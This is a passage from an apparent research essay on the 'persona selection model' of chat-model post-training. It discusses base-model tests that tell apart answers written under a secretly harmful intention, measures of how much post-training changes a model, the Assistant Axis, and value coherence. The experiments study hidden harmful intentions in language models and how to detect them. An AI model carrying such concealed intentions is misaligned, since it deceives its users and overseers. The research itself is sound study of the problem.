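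The comparison between harm and friendship is more informative because the two prompts had the same form and differed only in the intention. Much of the 0.94 may reflect the presence of a system prompt of any kind, since a header that mentioned only some hidden intention separated secretly harmful answers from unprompted ones just as well as the specific header did. The general header also perfectly separated unprompted answers from those of a model told to love owls, which had no hidden intention.

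Amram sees the results as confirming a prediction of the persona selection model. They do show that a character in the chat model writes in ways that a base model associates with that character. But the intention came from a prompt, not from post-training, so the test bears more on whether the old characters are still there (the second premise) than on where the Assistant came from. Any theory in which post-training leaves most of the predictive machinery alone would predict the same results. Amram also fine-tuned new copies of the chat model on the filtered answers, and the base model could still distinguish harm from friendship in their writing, at 0.92. This second test comes closer to testing a trained-in disposition, although these copies behaved no more harmfully than the controls. All the models had about 7 billion parameters.

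When Amram had the base model choose among six possible prompts, Amram had to leave out a description of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, because the base model chose it for any text that a chat model had written. So the base model already associates the Assistant's ordinary prose with that description. It may have learned the association from earlier Assistants, since recent pretraining text includes chatbot transcripts.

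### Three measures of "how much"

Concluding that post-training *mainly* selects a persona requires some measure of how much it adds. Researchers have reported three kinds of percentage, each of which measures something different.

| Measure | What it compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Share of latents | New dictionary entries with all entries | 134 of 73,728 latents in Gemma 2 2B are chat-only, or 0.2% |
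| Share of KL divergence | The gap in predictions that a set of latents closes with the whole gap | The 1,588 most chat-specific latents close 50% of it over nine early tokens |
| Share of variance | The spread of activations along some directions with their total spread | Persona space covers 19.4% to 33.6% on ordinary chat answers |

A share of latents counts a latent that is active once in a million tokens the same as one that shapes every answer. It also depends on the size of the dictionary and the penalty used in training. A share of KL divergence measures the effect on what the model writes, but only for the chosen texts and tokens. A share of variance, as Lu and colleagues use it, describes how activations differ between answers within one model, not how that model differs from the base model.

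Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 latents and only one of them, or 0.1%, is new. It activates with strength 2 at one token in a hundred, just before each answer begins, and makes the model speak as an AI. If the variance of everything else adds up to 100, this latent adds about 2² × 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.04, which is 0.04% of the total. But if the model would open half its answers as a human without this latent, the latent could account for most of the KL divergence at the first token.

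If post-training added the same vector to every activation, the change would shift their mean but account for none of their variance, however much it affected behaviour. So we can't conclude from the small share of chat-only latents that post-training adds little, or from the large share of KL divergence that it adds many new concepts. Either a few new latents with large effects or old concepts with new triggers would produce both figures.

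### From an axis to a set of values

The default Assistant lies at one end of the Assistant Axis in three models. Beckmann and Butlin call the Assistant a privileged persona and not a fleeting role, and they count something as a persona only if the model adopts a stable profile that can be identified again. The axis provides some evidence of such a profile, because the default answers share something that most role-play lacks, and the axis can be used to detect when a conversation has moved away from it. This evidence may not be enough to conclude that each model has one unified character with one coherent set of values.

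Values are harder to infer from a position. The angel and the demon lie at a similar distance from the Assistant, so personas with opposite values can have the same projection. Averaging also hides variation within the Assistant, because a model whose answers always project to 10 has the same mean as one whose answers alternate between 5 and 15.

Whether values are coherent depends on how choices fit together. Suppose an assistant prefers writing a poem to fixing a program, fixing a program to giving tax advice, and giving tax advice to writing a poem. No ranking of the three tasks fits those choices, and a single number attached to the assistant's answers would not reveal the cycle. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) uses a more suitable measure. It estimates how much Gemma 3 27B favours each of 500 tasks under each of fifteen persona prompts and with no persona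 prompt. The result for each persona, including the default Assistant, is a list of 500 numbers called a utility vector.

One could estimate the Assistant's utility vector separately in coding, therapy-like and philosophical conversations, and check how often its choices are circular in each. Similar vectors and few circular choices would be good evidence of one coherent set of values. If the vectors changed as the projection onto the Assistant Axis fell, the axis would at least indicate where the values measured in ordinary use stop applying. The persona selection model is compatible with either result, because Marks and colleagues describe the Assistant as a distribution over characters and don't claim that it is the same in every context.
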